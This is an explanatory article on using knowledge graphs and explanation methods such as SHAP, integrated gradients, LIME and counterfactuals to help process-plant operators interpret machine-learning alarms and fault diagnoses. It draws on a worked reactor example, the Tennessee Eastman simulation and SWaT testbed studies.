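# Knowledge graphs and explainable AI for industrial process models

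## Why operators need reasons, and what a knowledge graph is

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each joining two named things by a labelled link, such as "valve *feeds* reactor" or "fault *causes* symptom". Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced its output. Manufacturers train models on years of recorded sensor data to predict quality, flag odd behaviour and suggest adjustments. Operators must then decide, often quickly, whether to believe the results. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that a person can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the reasoning between them. A knowledge graph holds facts about equipment and causes in a form that people can read, so researchers keep proposing it as a companion to such models or a substitute for them.

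The person who has to decide is usually the operator, who monitors and adjusts a running process from a control room or on the shop floor. Operators matter most in process industries such as oil and gas, chemicals, paper, metals, cement and food, which turn raw materials into products by recipe or formula.

### What an operator does during an upset

Automation does most of the work during stable running. In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, a paper mostly by researchers at the automation company ABB, Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) point out that plants offer operators very little support in the harder periods of start-up, shutdown, transition and upset. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing the unexpected* that operators monitor the plant, manage alarms, diagnose problems and take control actions, but that in a highly automated plant they may spend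 long stretches only watching, until a controller fails and an alarm requires them to act.

Operators watch tags. A tag is the plant's identifier for one measured or controlled signal, such as a reactor temperature, and a plant may have several hundred. Physical laws relate the values to one another, so an operator can often judge the state of the plant from a few of them. In *Data in context*, Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021) observe that it is hard to know which few, because that changes with the situation. They also cite a 2001 figure of about 50 alarms an hour in the process industries.

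Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires operator action, generally set off when a measurement passes a fixed limit. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with language-model agents, describes the usual rule, in which a high alarm with limit L and margin h switches on when the measured value reaches L and clears only when the value falls below L − h. With a limit of 80 °C and a margin of 2 °C, an alarm that came on at 80 °C stays on until the temperature drops below 78 °C. Designers set the limit short of the point where a protective interlock, an automatic trip, takes over. If nobody corrects the cause, the interlock trips and the plant may stop. Acknowledging the alarm changes nothing in the process, and the alarm does not identify a remedy, so the operator has to work one out.

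Operators have little time for this. Amazu and colleagues used a simulated formaldehyde plant, and in one scenario the cooling water to a heat exchanger fails and only a worker out in the plant can repair it. The control-room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while other alarms flood the screen.

On 20 September 2022 a release of naphtha, a light and flammable petroleum liquid, caught fire at a refinery in Oregon, Ohio, and killed two workers. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the operators' console had averaged fewer than ten alarms an hour the day before. On the day of the fire it recorded 3,712 in twelve hours. Industry guidance defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. In the two hours before the accident, the console received between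 24 and 281 every ten minutes.

The most frequent alarm of the last 75 minutes was for high flow in the line from the coker gas plant to the drum that collects fuel gas. At one point it sounded 22 times in a minute. That line normally carried gas, but liquid naphtha was now flowing through it, so the alarm was a clue to the source of the trouble. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve that fed the naphtha stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the accident.

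The operators had the reading, but no time to connect "this meter is high" to "liquid is coming from there, so close that valve". A knowledge graph can store that kind of connection, though it would be too much to claim that one would have prevented the fire. The CSB proposed more ordinary remedies, including margins and delays that stop an alarm from repeating and clear authority for staff to halt work.

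### What the models put in front of the operator

Three kinds of model come up again and again in this field, and they leave the operator with different things to work out.

A soft sensor, such as the neural network proposed in *KANS* (2025), uses signals the plant already records to estimate a quantity that is slow or costly to measure. The operator sees a number, such as an estimated purity of 98.2%. If it starts to fall, nothing on the screen shows whether the product is getting worse or an input sensor has drifted. Boder, a process control consultant, writes in the article *Switching off* that many automatic controllers take soft-sensor values as inputs, so a bad estimate can move valves before anyone has looked at it.

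An anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it, which the operator sees as a warning light or a score. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (July 2026) reports that the specialty-chemicals company Albemarle runs thousands of principal component models in real time on five continents. A principal component model compresses many correlated signals into a few combinations, and engineers can use it to catch readings that do not fit the usual pattern. The flag does not identify the fault. Someone still has to find out which of several hundred tags triggered it, and whether the plant is in trouble or only in an operating state missing from the training data.

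A fault classifier goes further and identifies the fault. It learns from past examples that people have labelled and outputs one entry from a fixed list, such as "valve sticking", often with a probability. This is closest to what the operator wants, but it is easy to over-trust because a simple classifier outputs an entry from its list even when the real fault is not on it.

Some newer systems also recommend an action. Evonik, the German chemicals company, described one in *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026). Its engineers simulated more than a million operating states of their separation plants and used the results to train models that give operators a recommendation within seconds. The company reports about six percent less steam per unit of product in the first applications, and it leaves the final decision to the operator. Five years earlier, Kotriwala and colleagues had expected that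 in most cases the model would advise and a person would decide. That is already starting to change. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), which carries the vendor's announcement, describes a control platform that makes automated decisions as well as recommendations, with a live proof of concept at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi.

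### Why unexplained advice gets switched off

In a July 2026 Chemical Processing article, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, said that if something happens that nobody can explain, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. On this view, distrusting a black box is part of the job. Dow had tried an AI adviser for its process controllers on a few applications, with mixed results. Its specialists got little from it that they could not already see in existing monitoring tools. Ashcraft thought AI advisers would help newer staff more than veterans.

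That is one engineer's opinion, but there is a long precedent for it. Plants were using model predictive control, in which a computer uses a model of the process to work out moves for many valves at once, well before the current wave of AI. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* (2020), note that these moves can look wrong to an operator even when they are right, and the operator is responsible for the plant and can turn the controller off. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, reports a habit of turning it off among operators used to simple single-variable controllers, and concludes that people accept a recommendation more readily when they can see how the system reached it. Kotriwala and colleagues predict that operators will treat black-box models without explanations the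 same way, though they offer this as a thesis that still needs testing.

In Boder's experience, not understanding the controller is a reasonable reason for operators to switch it off, but only one of many. The model may no longer match the plant. A limit that operators care about may be missing. Operators may have gradually narrowed the permitted ranges until the controller has no room to work. Some people simply like running the unit themselves. An explanation solves few of these problems. When the model is wrong, operators are right to switch the controller off, and a persuasive explanation would do harm by delaying that decision.

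Operators can also accept a controller's actions without understanding them. Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about two operators on the same type of unit. When a cooling fan belt broke, one foresaw that the controller would cut the feed in response to the rising temperature, adjusted its model to hold the rate during repairs, and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. The other had left the system on and accepted what it did, and when it cut the feed, she could say only that the controller had done it. This is close to what researchers call overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong, though nothing in the story shows that the cut was a mistake. How often operators accept advice is therefore a poor measure of whether they understand it.

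According to *Whether to trust* (2024), people can trust a system directly if they can follow its reasoning and find that it matches what they already know to be sensible. Everyone else needs outside reassurance, from an expert or a test record. A good record may be enough for a purity estimate on an ordinary day, but it helps less in an upset, when past performance may not carry over. The operator then needs a reason in terms of valves, flows and temperatures.

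### A knowledge graph of one reactor

The basic unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The World Wide Web Consortium maintains RDF, the standard format for such data. Its *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) uses the same three parts but calls the relation a "predicate". A set of triples makes a graph, because the object of one triple can be the subject of another.

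The table below uses an invented reactor as an example. The vessel holds a reaction that gives off heat, an agitator stirs the contents, and coolant runs through a jacket around the vessel wall.

| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | temperature tag TI-101 | detects | high reactor temperature |
| 2 | coolant flow tag FI-102 | detects | low coolant flow |
| 3 | coolant valve V-102 | can develop | valve sticking |
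| 4 | agitator A-1 | can develop | slow stirring |
| 5 | valve sticking | causes | low coolant flow |
| 6 | low coolant flow | causes | high reactor temperature |
| 7 | slow stirring | causes | high reactor temperature |
| 8 | high reactor temperature | can spoil | product batch B-17 |

An engineer would say "valve sticking lowers coolant flow" and "low coolant flow raises temperature". Triples 5 and 6 reword those sentences so that they can be linked. If TI-101 goes high, a program can start there and follow the causal links backwards through high temperature, low coolant flow and valve sticking to V-102. This chain is called a graph path, and a person can read it as a reason. A second path leads through slow stirring to the agitator. The graph cannot determine which path is right, but it shows where to look. If FI-102 is also low, the valve is the likelier root cause, meaning the fault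 that set off the other abnormal readings. If the coolant flow is normal, the agitator is worth checking.

The ontology defines which classes of thing can appear in the table and which relations may join them. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) notes that an ontology can itself be a graph, stored inside the larger one. For the reactor, the ontology would list tags, equipment, conditions and batches as classes, and would specify that *detects* runs from a tag to a condition and *causes* from one condition to another. Software can then reject a nonsensical entry such as "batch B-17 causes coolant valve V-102". An ontology, or a set of rules beside it, can also hold general statements, such as "if one condition causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first is a possible cause of the third". Software can apply this rule to triples 5 and 6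 to infer that valve sticking is a possible cause of high reactor temperature, a fact that nobody typed in.

Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Knowledge Graphs*, the standard introduction to the subject, that the definition of the term is contentious. They define a knowledge graph broadly as "a graph of data intended to accumulate and convey knowledge" about the real world, with nodes for things and edges for relations. Edges are enough to express simple facts, but general statements require an ontology or rules.

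The W3C document treats each asserted triple as a claim that something is true, and a claim can be false. If triple 7 does not hold for this reactor, every explanation that uses it is wrong. The same document describes RDF graphs as static snapshots. The table does not show whether the valve is sticking now, or how many minutes pass between a loss of coolant and a rise in temperature. Live readings have to come from the plant's own data, and somebody has to record or estimate the delays. Building a graph of a real unit takes far more work than inventing this table, which took a few minutes.

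### Three questions, and three uses for the graph

Researchers can give an operator reasons for a prediction in two broad ways. The first is to train any kind of model and compute an explanation afterwards, usually by feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. Shapley values are the best-known way of computing these scores. The second is to build a model that a person can read directly. Kotriwala and colleagues give the example of linear regression, in which each input has a single visible weight. An explanation computed afterwards comes from a separate procedure, which can misrepresent the model. A directly readable model avoids this problem, although a regression with 300 weights is hard to read in practice.

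It is easy to confuse a model's accuracy with the faithfulness of its explanation. Suppose the reactor's fault classifier outputs "valve sticking", and the screen supports this with the path from V-102 to TI-101. Accuracy concerns whether the valve is in fact sticking and how often the classifier gets such cases right, while faithfulness concerns whether the explanation reports what the classifier actually relied on. Perhaps most valve faults in the training data happened in summer, and the classifier relies on the temperature of the incoming cooling water. The output may then be correct, and the path may exist in the plant, but the explanation misrepresents how the classifier reached its output. It reassures the operator without warning that the classifier may fail in winter.

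The remaining question is whether the operator makes better decisions with the explanation than without it in the minutes available. A correct prediction with a faithful explanation may not help if the explanation takes too long to read or only repeats what an experienced operator already knew. Kotriwala and colleagues cite research in which more transparency made people worse at spotting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. When they wrote, they knew of only one publication on explanation methods that had measured how long people took to understand an explanation.

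A knowledge graph can be used in three places, and each raises a different one of these questions most sharply. First, it can explain a black-box model. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026) does this by storing a model's results beside facts about the plant, so that an explanation can draw on both. This does not change the accuracy of the predictions, but it is uncertain whether the explanation is faithful to the model, since a plausible explanation of the plant is easy to mistake for an explanation of the model.

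Engineers can add a knowledge graph to a black-box model by turning the graph into numbers that the model takes as extra input, or by using the graph's links to decide which tags the model should combine. Accuracy may improve, particularly for faults with few recorded examples, but the operator may still see an output with no reason attached.

The graph can also replace the black box, as in the search backwards from TI-101, where the path is the reasoning that produced the answer. This makes the explanation faithful with almost no extra work. The weak point is accuracy, because this kind of search cannot find a cause that nobody has put in the graph.

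## How feature attributions and other explanation methods work

An engineer can compute feature attributions, and several other kinds of explanation, without a knowledge graph.

Process engineers were already scoring tags with principal component models before they used more general explanation methods. These models rebuild the readings from a compressed form and raise an alarm when the total squared difference between the real and rebuilt readings passes a limit. The total has one term per tag, so an engineer can plot the terms as bars and look for the tallest. *ABIGX* (Zhuo, Qian and colleagues, 2023) counts this "contribution plot" among the standard diagnostic tools for such detectors. A classifier that outputs a label such as "valve sticking" has no such sum over tags, so explaining it takes a more general method.

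### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who cooperated. In an explanation, the inputs stand in for the players and the model's output for the payout. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the most widely used software for computing them. The formula for input *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

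Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the readings in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in output when input *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*.

In the same invented reactor, a model predicts the risk that a batch will be off-specification, meaning outside its quality limits. The coolant flow tag reads low and the reactor temperature tag reads high. The model predicts a risk of 0.10 with neither signal known, 0.30 with only coolant flow known, 0.50 with only temperature known, and 0.90 with both known.

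The two inputs, flow and temperature, can be added in two orders. If flow comes first, it raises the risk by 0.20 and temperature then adds 0.60. If temperature comes first, it adds 0.40 and flow adds another 0.40. Averaging over the two orders gives flow (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30 and temperature (0.60 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.50. These scores sum to 0.80, the rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.90. Shapley values always sum to the total change in the model's output.

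The ranking can mislead even though the arithmetic is right. In this incident, low coolant flow caused the high temperature, but temperature ranks higher because the model responds more strongly to it. An operator who takes the tallest bar for the root cause will start in the wrong place. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) describe engineers handing over a ranked list of influential variables to decision-makers, who read it causally and want to know what a feasible change would do. Some researchers therefore add causal knowledge. In *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025) use SHAP to pick out the most influential signals, as few as 10 of 52, and then run algorithms that estimate which signal drives which.

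A model will not run on half its inputs, so the software has to fill in the missing readings. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) lists the usual choices: a fixed value such as the mean, values drawn from past data as if the inputs were independent, or values that fit the readings already known. The amount of computing is also an obstacle, because the number of possible groups of inputs doubles with every input added, and fifty inputs give more than a thousand trillion groups. Most software therefore uses only a sample of the groups, although an exact shortcut exists for models made of decision trees.

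The operator usually sees a waterfall plot, in which a bar for each tag shows how much it raised or lowered the output from its average value. *ASTRO* (2026), an anomaly detector for industrial control systems, includes a waterfall plot for a confirmed attack, with red bars for sensors that raised the anomaly score and blue bars for those that lowered it. The level sensors under attack and the pumps connected to them contributed most. Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020), in *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing*, give production planners Shapley values for a pass-or-fail quality prediction and a curve showing how the prediction would change as one input varies. Their data were partly artificial, so the work demonstrates a format but does not measure its benefit.

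### Integrated gradients and LIME

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The method starts at a reference set of readings, the baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual readings, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

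*F* is the model, *x* the actual readings and *x′* the baseline, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual readings. The scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs at *x* and *x′*. Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals, so an engineer cannot use it on a vendor's model that exposes only inputs and outputs. SHAP can work on such a model by running it many times.

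For the reactor, suppose the risk is 0.10 + 0.20*f* + 0.40*t* + 0.20*ft*, where *f* and *t* measure how abnormal the flow and the temperature are, from 0 (normal) to 1 (the present readings). This formula gives the four risks above if an unknown signal counts as normal. On the straight line from normal to the present readings, *f* and *t* both equal *α*. The gradient for flow is then 0.20 + 0.20*α*, which averages 0.30, and the gradient for temperature is 0.40 + 0.20*α*, which averages 0.50. These averages match the Shapley values, though the two methods can differ on a more complicated model.

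Attributions depend heavily on the baseline. If an engineer picks a reference day on which the coolant flow was already low, flow does not change between baseline and alarm, so it scores zero and temperature is credited with the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.90. According to *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people generally choose an input that gives a neutral prediction, such as a black image for an image model. A plant has no obvious equivalent. A row of zeros in raw units describes a plant that is shut down, and the average of several operating modes may be a state in which the unit has never run.

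LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) only needs to be able to run the model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the present readings, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple, usually linear, equation to the results, giving more weight to the closest copies. The equation's coefficients serve as scores. The reactor model has slopes of 0.40 for flow and 0.60 for temperature very close to the present readings. These slopes describe the effect of a small further change, not how the risk reached 0.90, so they do not sum to the rise in risk. The bar chart looks much the same as SHAP's, so the operator could easily miss the difference in meaning.

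| Method, for the same alarm | Coolant flow | Reactor temperature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, normal baseline | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with flow already low | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| LIME, very close to the present readings | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

LIME alters copies of the input at random, and SHAP samples random groups of features, so two runs on the same alarm can return somewhat different scores. A control-room operator could mistake the difference for a change in the plant.

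### Counterfactuals, past cases and fitted rules

A counterfactual explanation states which change to the inputs would have changed the prediction. The software searches for altered readings that would bring the model's output to a chosen target. If the reactor's alarm limit is a risk of 0.60, the operator might see: "With normal coolant flow, the risk would have been 0.50, and there would have been no alarm."

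A normal temperature would also have cleared the alarm, with a lower risk of 0.30, so a program that looks for the largest drop would suggest that change. But an operator can't set the temperature directly, so somebody has to give the software a list of the things an operator can adjust, chiefly valves, pumps and setpoints. Even then, the predicted risk can be wrong for the real plant. The software predicted 0.50 for a restored coolant flow because it changed that reading and left the others alone. In the reactor, restoring the flow would also lower the temperature, and the risk would fall toward 0.10.

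Zhuo and colleagues show that fault reconstruction, an older technique, belongs to this family. It looks for the smallest correction that brings a faulty reading back within normal limits. They also prove that, for fault detectors, this is the same mathematical problem as an adversarial attack, which looks for a small alteration that fools a model. The smallest change that clears an alarm may therefore exploit a quirk of the model and not correspond to any repair.

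Case-based explanation uses a measure of similarity to search an archive for past episodes that resemble the present readings. The operator might see three such episodes, with their trends and a note of what the crew found. This suits people who already reason from experience, but its usefulness depends on the measure of similarity. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, point out that distances computed over many raw readings become unreliable, so they compress the readings before searching. They used data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers attack on purpose to produce labelled examples. Even after compression, normal and abnormal states overlapped heavily. A past case can also resemble the present one in ways that had no influence on the model's output. Such a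 case may help explain the plant's behaviour, but it doesn't explain the model's output.

Rules or a small decision tree fitted to the model give the operator something closer to a procedure. An engineer runs the model on many sets of readings and trains a small tree to reproduce its outputs. For the reactor and a limit of 0.60, the result would be one rule: "if coolant flow is low and temperature is high, expect an off-specification batch". The rule agrees with the model in all four combinations of normal and abnormal readings. It can be wrong for readings in between, such as when both signals are halfway to their alarm values, because it must treat each signal as either normal or abnormal. Engineers can measure how often the tree and the model agree, but a figure such as 95% does not show whether the disagreements occur during normal operation or during upsets.

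### Integrated gradients against SHAP on a simulated plant

Much of the evidence on attribution methods comes from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. A reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper turn several feeds into two products. Researchers can switch on any of 20 disturbances, so they know the true fault and can check a diagnosis against it.

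Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, used the simulation to compare integrated gradients with SHAP. Their fault classifier was a long short-term memory (LSTM) neural network, which processes a sequence of measurements and carries information forward from earlier steps. They averaged and normalised each method's scores over the first 100 samples after each disturbance began, then compared the highest-scoring signals. They report 99% accuracy on each of the two faults they examine in detail, but no single figure for all 20.

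Integrated gradients and SHAP agreed on most faults. In fault 11, for example, the temperature of the reactor's incoming cooling water varies at random, and both methods gave their top three scores to the reactor temperature, the cooling water valve and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor. They differed only on which came first. Integrated gradients ranked the valve (5.01) above the reactor temperature (4.34), while SHAP ranked the reactor temperature (5.74) above the valve (4.00).

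The methods disagreed on fault 8, in which the composition of a feed stream varies. Integrated gradients scored the reactor's outlet cooling water temperature highest (6.37), well ahead of the cooling water valve (1.62). SHAP gave its highest scores to compressor work (5.04) and the separator's outlet cooling water temperature (2.28). An operator would have checked different equipment depending on the method used. The methods also disagreed on faults 12, 18 and 20.

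Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP the more informative method on faults 8, 12 and 18. For fault 8, they argue that the signals SHAP picked had deviated more from normal operation, which they expect near the root cause because the control system absorbs disturbances further away. This is a reasonable point about the plant, but it does not show which method more faithfully explains the network. The network may well have recognised fault 8 from the reactor's cooling water. A direct test would scramble each method's top signals and measure how far the classifier's accuracy fell.

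Another result for fault 11 shows how easily a symptom can be mistaken for a cause. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023) applied SHAP to a different classifier, found that reactor temperature ranked highest, and counted it as the true root cause. The disturbance is in the incoming cooling water, whose temperature is not recorded, so no attribution method could have given it a score. Reactor temperature is one of the measured variables closest to the disturbance.

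SHAP's advantage does not hold for all data. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) compared explanations with the labelled causes of anomalies in two datasets, from building ventilation units and aircraft flights. Integrated gradients made significantly smaller errors than SHAP or LIME on both. A plant should therefore test the methods on its own recorded faults before choosing one.

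### Correlated tags

Tags on a plant are correlated, which is a problem for any method that alters them one at a time. Suppose the software replaces the coolant flow reading with one from an ordinary day but leaves the valve position at "closed". The attribution then depends on the model's output for a state that the plant cannot reach and the training data did not contain.

Attribution methods also split credit among correlated tags. Suppose the reactor gets a second thermometer that always gives the same reading as the first. The reactor and the risk haven't changed, but over the six possible orders of three inputs, coolant flow now averages 0.33 and each thermometer 0.23, because whichever thermometer is added second contributes nothing. Flow moves to the top of the list only because of the extra thermometer.

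Grouping related tags before computing the scores corrects this. If the software treats the two thermometers as one input, the scores return to 0.30 for flow and 0.50 for temperature. Adding the separate thermometer scores afterwards is not equivalent, because it gives 0.47 for temperature and leaves flow at 0.33.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues compared two ways of tracing anomalies to their source, using data from the SWaT test plant. One groups the inputs by device or process stage before computing Shapley values, and the other runs ordinary SHAP on every input and sums the scores afterwards. Their anomaly detector, which read ten seconds of data at a time, caught 21 of 28 attacks. Among those 21, grouping first identified the right sensor or actuator in 14, against 6 for summing afterwards, and the right process stage in 19, against 8. In one attack on a chemical sensor, grouping first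 gave that sensor 91.7% of the total importance, while ordinary SHAP gave it 17.8% and scattered the rest. The gap is wide, although the study covers one detector on one plant and the comparison favours the researchers' own method.

Mishra and colleagues compare each tag with its own values from three periods of normal operation, chosen because all the other tags then looked most like they do now. A temperature's score therefore depends on whether it is unusual given the other tags. In one of their comparisons on SWaT, ordinary SHAP placed 5.5% of the manipulated sensors in its top three, the grouped method of Franco de la Peña and colleagues placed 39.3%, and the method of Mishra and colleagues placed 53.7%. They also report that their method consistently recovered faults they had planted in data from a working blast furnace with over 100 sensors.

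Shapley values are not always worth computing, even with an ideal detector. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, assume a detector built from the exact probabilities. They prove that if the sensors are independent, a sensor's Shapley value is a fixed multiple of the score the detector would give that sensor alone, so the extra computation gains nothing. They then consider two correlated sensors, of which only one can be faulty. For very strong correlations, the Shapley value locates the fault better than the sensor's own score if the correlation is positive, and worse if it is negative. This two-sensor setting is narrow, since a plant has hundreds of tags with correlations of both signs.

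### Time lags

A fault takes time to spread, and an alarm may come early or late in that process. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) studied 156 cases of tampering with a known sensor or actuator, using two water testbeds (one of them SWaT) and the Tennessee Eastman simulation. They trained several detectors, waited for each to raise an alarm, and ranked the tags at that moment.

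The simplest method ranked tags by how far each reading departed from the detector's prediction. It put the altered tag first in at most 39% of detected cases. SHAP did worse. With one type of network, it placed the altered tag 22% of the way down the list on average, compared with 19% for the simple ranking. These results are a reason for caution about showing operators the top three tags.

Much of the difficulty of attributing a fault comes from timing. The detectors used windows of 50 time steps. If the alarm comes a few steps after the fault begins, the window holds mostly normal data and there is little to attribute. If it comes late, the rest of the plant has reacted and dozens of tags look abnormal. In one SWaT attack, an attacker falsified a chemical sensor's reading, which shut down a treatment stage. The detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, when the total error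 across all tags had grown.

The explanation methods performed better when Fung and colleagues used a window that began exactly when the fault did. With the same type of network, LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security work, ranked the altered tag 11% of the way down the list instead of 25%. Nobody on a real plant knows when a fault began, so the researchers' practical remedy was to combine several methods and compute the scores 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. That delay is acceptable on a slow process, though some operators would want to act sooner.

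Software can also score points in time instead of tags. Franco de la Peña and colleagues did this by grouping all readings from the same second. The operator then sees when the abnormal behaviour entered the window, which helps to separate the readings that changed first from those that followed.

### Control loops that hide the fault

Automatic control can mask a fault. Suppose the cooling water supplied to the reactor gets warmer. The temperature controller opens the coolant valve further and keeps the reactor at its setpoint, so the only visible change is in the valve. An attribution that ranks the valve first is faithful to the model and correctly identifies the visible change, but an operator could conclude that the valve is broken when it is working correctly.

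The Tennessee Eastman results show the same pattern. Gravanis and colleagues note that the control system stabilises the whole plant mainly through the reactor, so many disturbances end up affecting its cooling. For faults that act on the reactor, the reactor temperature, the cooling water temperature and the cooling water valve account for most of the attribution. A list of the top three tags may therefore look much the same for warmer cooling water and a sticking cooling valve, although the first calls for a check on the water supply and the second for a valve repair.

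Leaving valve positions out of the model would make matters worse, because they may be the only data that show the fault. But including them also causes a problem, because explanation methods can handle on/off actuators poorly. Fung and colleagues found that these methods placed actuators with a continuous range in the top 6% of the list on average, but placed on/off actuators about a quarter of the way down or lower. They suggest this is probably because the methods treat "on" and "off" as points on a scale and score settings in between that do not exist.

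Grouping by subsystem helps here too. If the software scores the coolant valve, the coolant flow and the reactor temperature as one cooling loop, it no longer matters which of them the controller has disturbed. In another SWaT attack, grouping by device led Franco de la Peña and colleagues to the wrong valve, but grouping by process stage still gave the right stage 70.8% of the importance. An operator who sees "cooling loop" instead of a tag name knows which part of the plant to search, but still has to work out whether the valve is at fault or is responding to a fault elsewhere.

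## Building a graph from sensor data, documents and expertise

Software can tell a sticking coolant valve from one that is responding correctly to warm water only if someone has supplied facts about how the cooling loop works. Engineers usually supply these facts in roughly the same order. They choose an ontology, map tags and database fields to its classes, turn streams of readings into events, add the process order and equipment layout, then the causal links, and check the result. If the check fails, they often have to go back several steps.

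### Choosing an ontology

Few projects write an ontology from scratch. *On A Semantic Model and Knowledge Graph Based Approach to Enable Transparency*, by Bischof, Filtz and colleagues, describes work in progress at a medium-sized manufacturer of die-cast parts, which are made by forcing molten metal into a mould with a piston. The model they presented in September 2025 takes general categories from one published ontology, terms for sensor readings from another and terms for remedial procedures from a third, and adds new classes for castings and failures. *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, by Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026), uses patterns that follow German engineering standards, with separate standards for process steps, the hierarchy of modules and components, and faults and their symptoms.

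The Semantic Sensor Network ontology, which W3C (2017) published with the Open Geospatial Consortium, describes sensor readings. Its central class is the observation, a single act of measuring or estimating something. An observation has exactly one sensor, one thing observed (the "feature of interest") and one property of that thing, such as temperature. It also has at least one result, a phenomenon time (when the value applied to the plant) and a result time (when the observation was complete).

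The time a sample is drawn and the time its result is reported can be hours apart. Suppose an operator draws a sample at 14:00, a pump fails at 15:00, and the laboratory reports an impurity at 16:00. If the graph stores only the result time, the impurity seems to follow the pump failure, and a program may wrongly treat the failure as its cause.

The ontology counts people and software as sensors, so an operator's note that the product looks cloudy and a soft sensor's purity estimate fit the same pattern as a thermometer reading. The graph can therefore record which values came from a model. But the ontology covers only measurement and the actions of devices such as valves. It has no relation for one fault causing another or one pipe feeding another, so a graph built on it alone could not explain an alarm.

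### Mapping tags and database fields

A mapping is a rule that turns a row of an existing database into triples. For the reactor, one rule might create a sensor for each row of the instrument list with type TI and record that it observes the temperature of the equipment in column four. Ten or twenty such rules can cover thousands of tags.

*Towards a knowledge graph framework for ad hoc analysis in manufacturing* (Meyers, Vangheluwe and colleagues, 2024) lists 24 requirements for a manufacturing graph, drawn from eight industrial cases ranging from compressor parts to horticultural robots. The framework lets an engineer import data, map it or link to it. Importing copies the data into the graph, where it can fall out of date. Mapping leaves the data in its original database, and software translates each graph query into a query on that database. Answers are therefore current, but renaming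 a database column can break the mapping. Linking stores only a reference to the data, so another program has to fetch the values.

Mundane mapping errors do a lot of damage because they affect every explanation that uses the tag, and readers can't detect them from the wording. For example, the instrument list may place TI-101 on the reactor although technicians moved it to the outlet pipe years ago. Two production lines may both have a TI-101, or one database may store temperatures in Fahrenheit and another in Celsius.

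### One minute of reactor data

Suppose the invented reactor records both of its tags every ten seconds. The high-temperature limit is still 80 °C, and the low-flow limit is 12 cubic metres an hour.

| Time | TI-101, reactor temperature (°C) | FI-102, coolant flow (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:00 | 79.4 | 12.6 |
| 14:03:10 | 79.5 | 12.2 |
| 14:03:20 | 79.6 | 11.8 |
| 14:03:30 | 79.8 | 11.5 |
| 14:03:40 | 80.0 | 11.4 |
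| 14:03:50 | 80.3 | 11.4 |

In the Semantic Sensor Network ontology, the temperature reading at 14:03:40 becomes a node of its own, the subject of seven triples:

| Relation | Object |
|---|---|
| is a | observation |
| made by sensor | TI-101 |
| has feature of interest | the reactor |
| observed property | temperature |
| phenomenon time | 14:03:40 |
| result time | 14:03:41 |
| has result | 80.0 °C |

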